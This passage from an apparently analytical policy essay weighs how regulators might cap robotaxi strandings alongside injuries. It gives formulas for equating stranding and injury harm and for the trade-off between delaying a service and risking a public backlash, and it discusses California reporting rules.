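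There are reasons to count narrowly. The California DMV used to make companies report every time a test car left autonomous mode, even when a safety driver took over as a precaution. It dropped this requirement because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the figures gave no meaningful insight into safety. Counting every brief stop could likewise penalise cars for sensible caution. But counting only the cars that someone had to fetch leaves out most of the time that people spent stuck in or behind a Waymo that night.

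The department can restrict a company's service immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury. Strandings would probably not qualify unless they blocked ambulances or left cars where others might hit them. The department can also restrict a permit for breach of any of its deployment rules, including the 30-second rule.

### A threshold with two parts

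A two-part threshold would keep a limit on injuries and add a limit on strandings. The second limit would need to cover both how often people are stranded and how long it takes them to reach someone who can free them. In Wuhan, Lu reached an employee who could only promise that a specialist was coming, so a rule about answering calls would not have been enough.

A limit based only on how often passengers are stranded could favour a company whose passengers spend more time stuck overall. Suppose that in every 10,000 rides, one company strands one passenger and takes two hours to free them, while another strands five and frees each in five minutes. The first company's passengers are stuck for 120 minutes in total and the second's for 25, but only the first company would meet a limit of one stranding per 10,000 rides.

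Limits on failures that strand or confuse people are harder to set than limits on injuries, because injury rates can be compared with those of human drivers. Taxis also break down and leave people at the roadside, but there is no comparable count of how often, so a regulator can't yet set the limit at the human level.

One option is to look for the point at which strandings cost as much as injuries. If injuries happen once in a million rides, that point is

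stranding rate = (injury rate × *H*) / *S*

If *H* is 1,000 and *S* is 10, halving the strandings does more good than halving the injuries once strandings exceed 1 in 10,000 rides. If *S* is 1, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. Nobody has measured *H* or *S*, so the calculation is only as good as the values chosen for them. Even so, using it would make the choice between 50 and 500 strandings a week depend on an explicit judgement about how bad a stranding is.

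The two limits need not conflict. A company that frees stuck passengers faster has a lower *S*, so its cars can stop at smaller risks. In the invented fleet, cutting the harm of a stop from 10 to 1 would lower the best cut-off from 1% to 0.1% and halve the injuries, from 9 to 4.5. There would be ten times as many strandings, but each would do a tenth as much harm.

A requirement on how quickly people get help matters most when they can't end the failure themselves, so a smart speaker hardly needs one. For a bank's chatbot, the time to reach an employee who can change the account probably matters more than how often the bot fails. For a software agent, the comparable measure is how quickly the user can stop it and undo what it did, which a company could test before release.

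### Whether the second part would cost lives

The main objection to adding conditions for deployment is that each one delays cars that save lives. In the two RAND scenarios, a six-month delay would lead to about 13,000 more deaths by 2070. That figure depends on the cars eventually driving 80% of all American miles, but no plausible number of people waiting in stopped cars seems to outweigh those deaths.

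The tests would take little time. A large fleet could complete the stranding test in a day, and a small one in a month. The delay would come from fixing a service that failed. A regulator could reduce it by letting the service run in the meantime with fewer cars, or only outside storms and big events. California's rules already allow such limits on services with permits. The cars would still gather experience, though more slowly.

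Supporters of a stranding limit can reply that a backlash also costs time. Suppose the limit delays a service by *d* years, while launching without it carries a probability *b* of a backlash that halts the service for *h* years. The limit then saves time only if

*d* < *b* × *h*

Avoiding a 20% chance of a two-year halt would justify a delay of up to about five months. Avoiding another partial freeze like the one after Wuhan would justify less than three months' delay, even if the freeze were otherwise certain. Cruise lost its whole programme, but that followed an injury and a false report. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that allowing cars only slightly safer than humans could backfire when people overreact to crashes. There is less evidence so far for the same argument about strandings.

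A limit on strandings is easier to defend by the disruption they directly cause passengers, other road users and emergency crews than by their effect on public acceptance. A company already has a reason to worry about losing its riders, but much less reason to worry about people who never booked a ride, and a regulator is best placed to protect those people.

Engineers under pressure to meet a stranding limit could make the cars drive less cautiously. Strandings show up in the data within hours and injuries only after months, so the stranding figures would improve at once, but any extra injuries might go unnoticed for much longer.

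Regulators would need an earlier warning, and California already collects data that might provide one. During testing, companies must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, whenever the car slows by at least 3 metres per second at more than 5 metres per second squared. If strandings fell while hard braking rose, the cars might be driving less safely. But when a robotaxi forces its way across a junction where the traffic lights are out, another driver may have to brake, and the company's reports would not include that braking.
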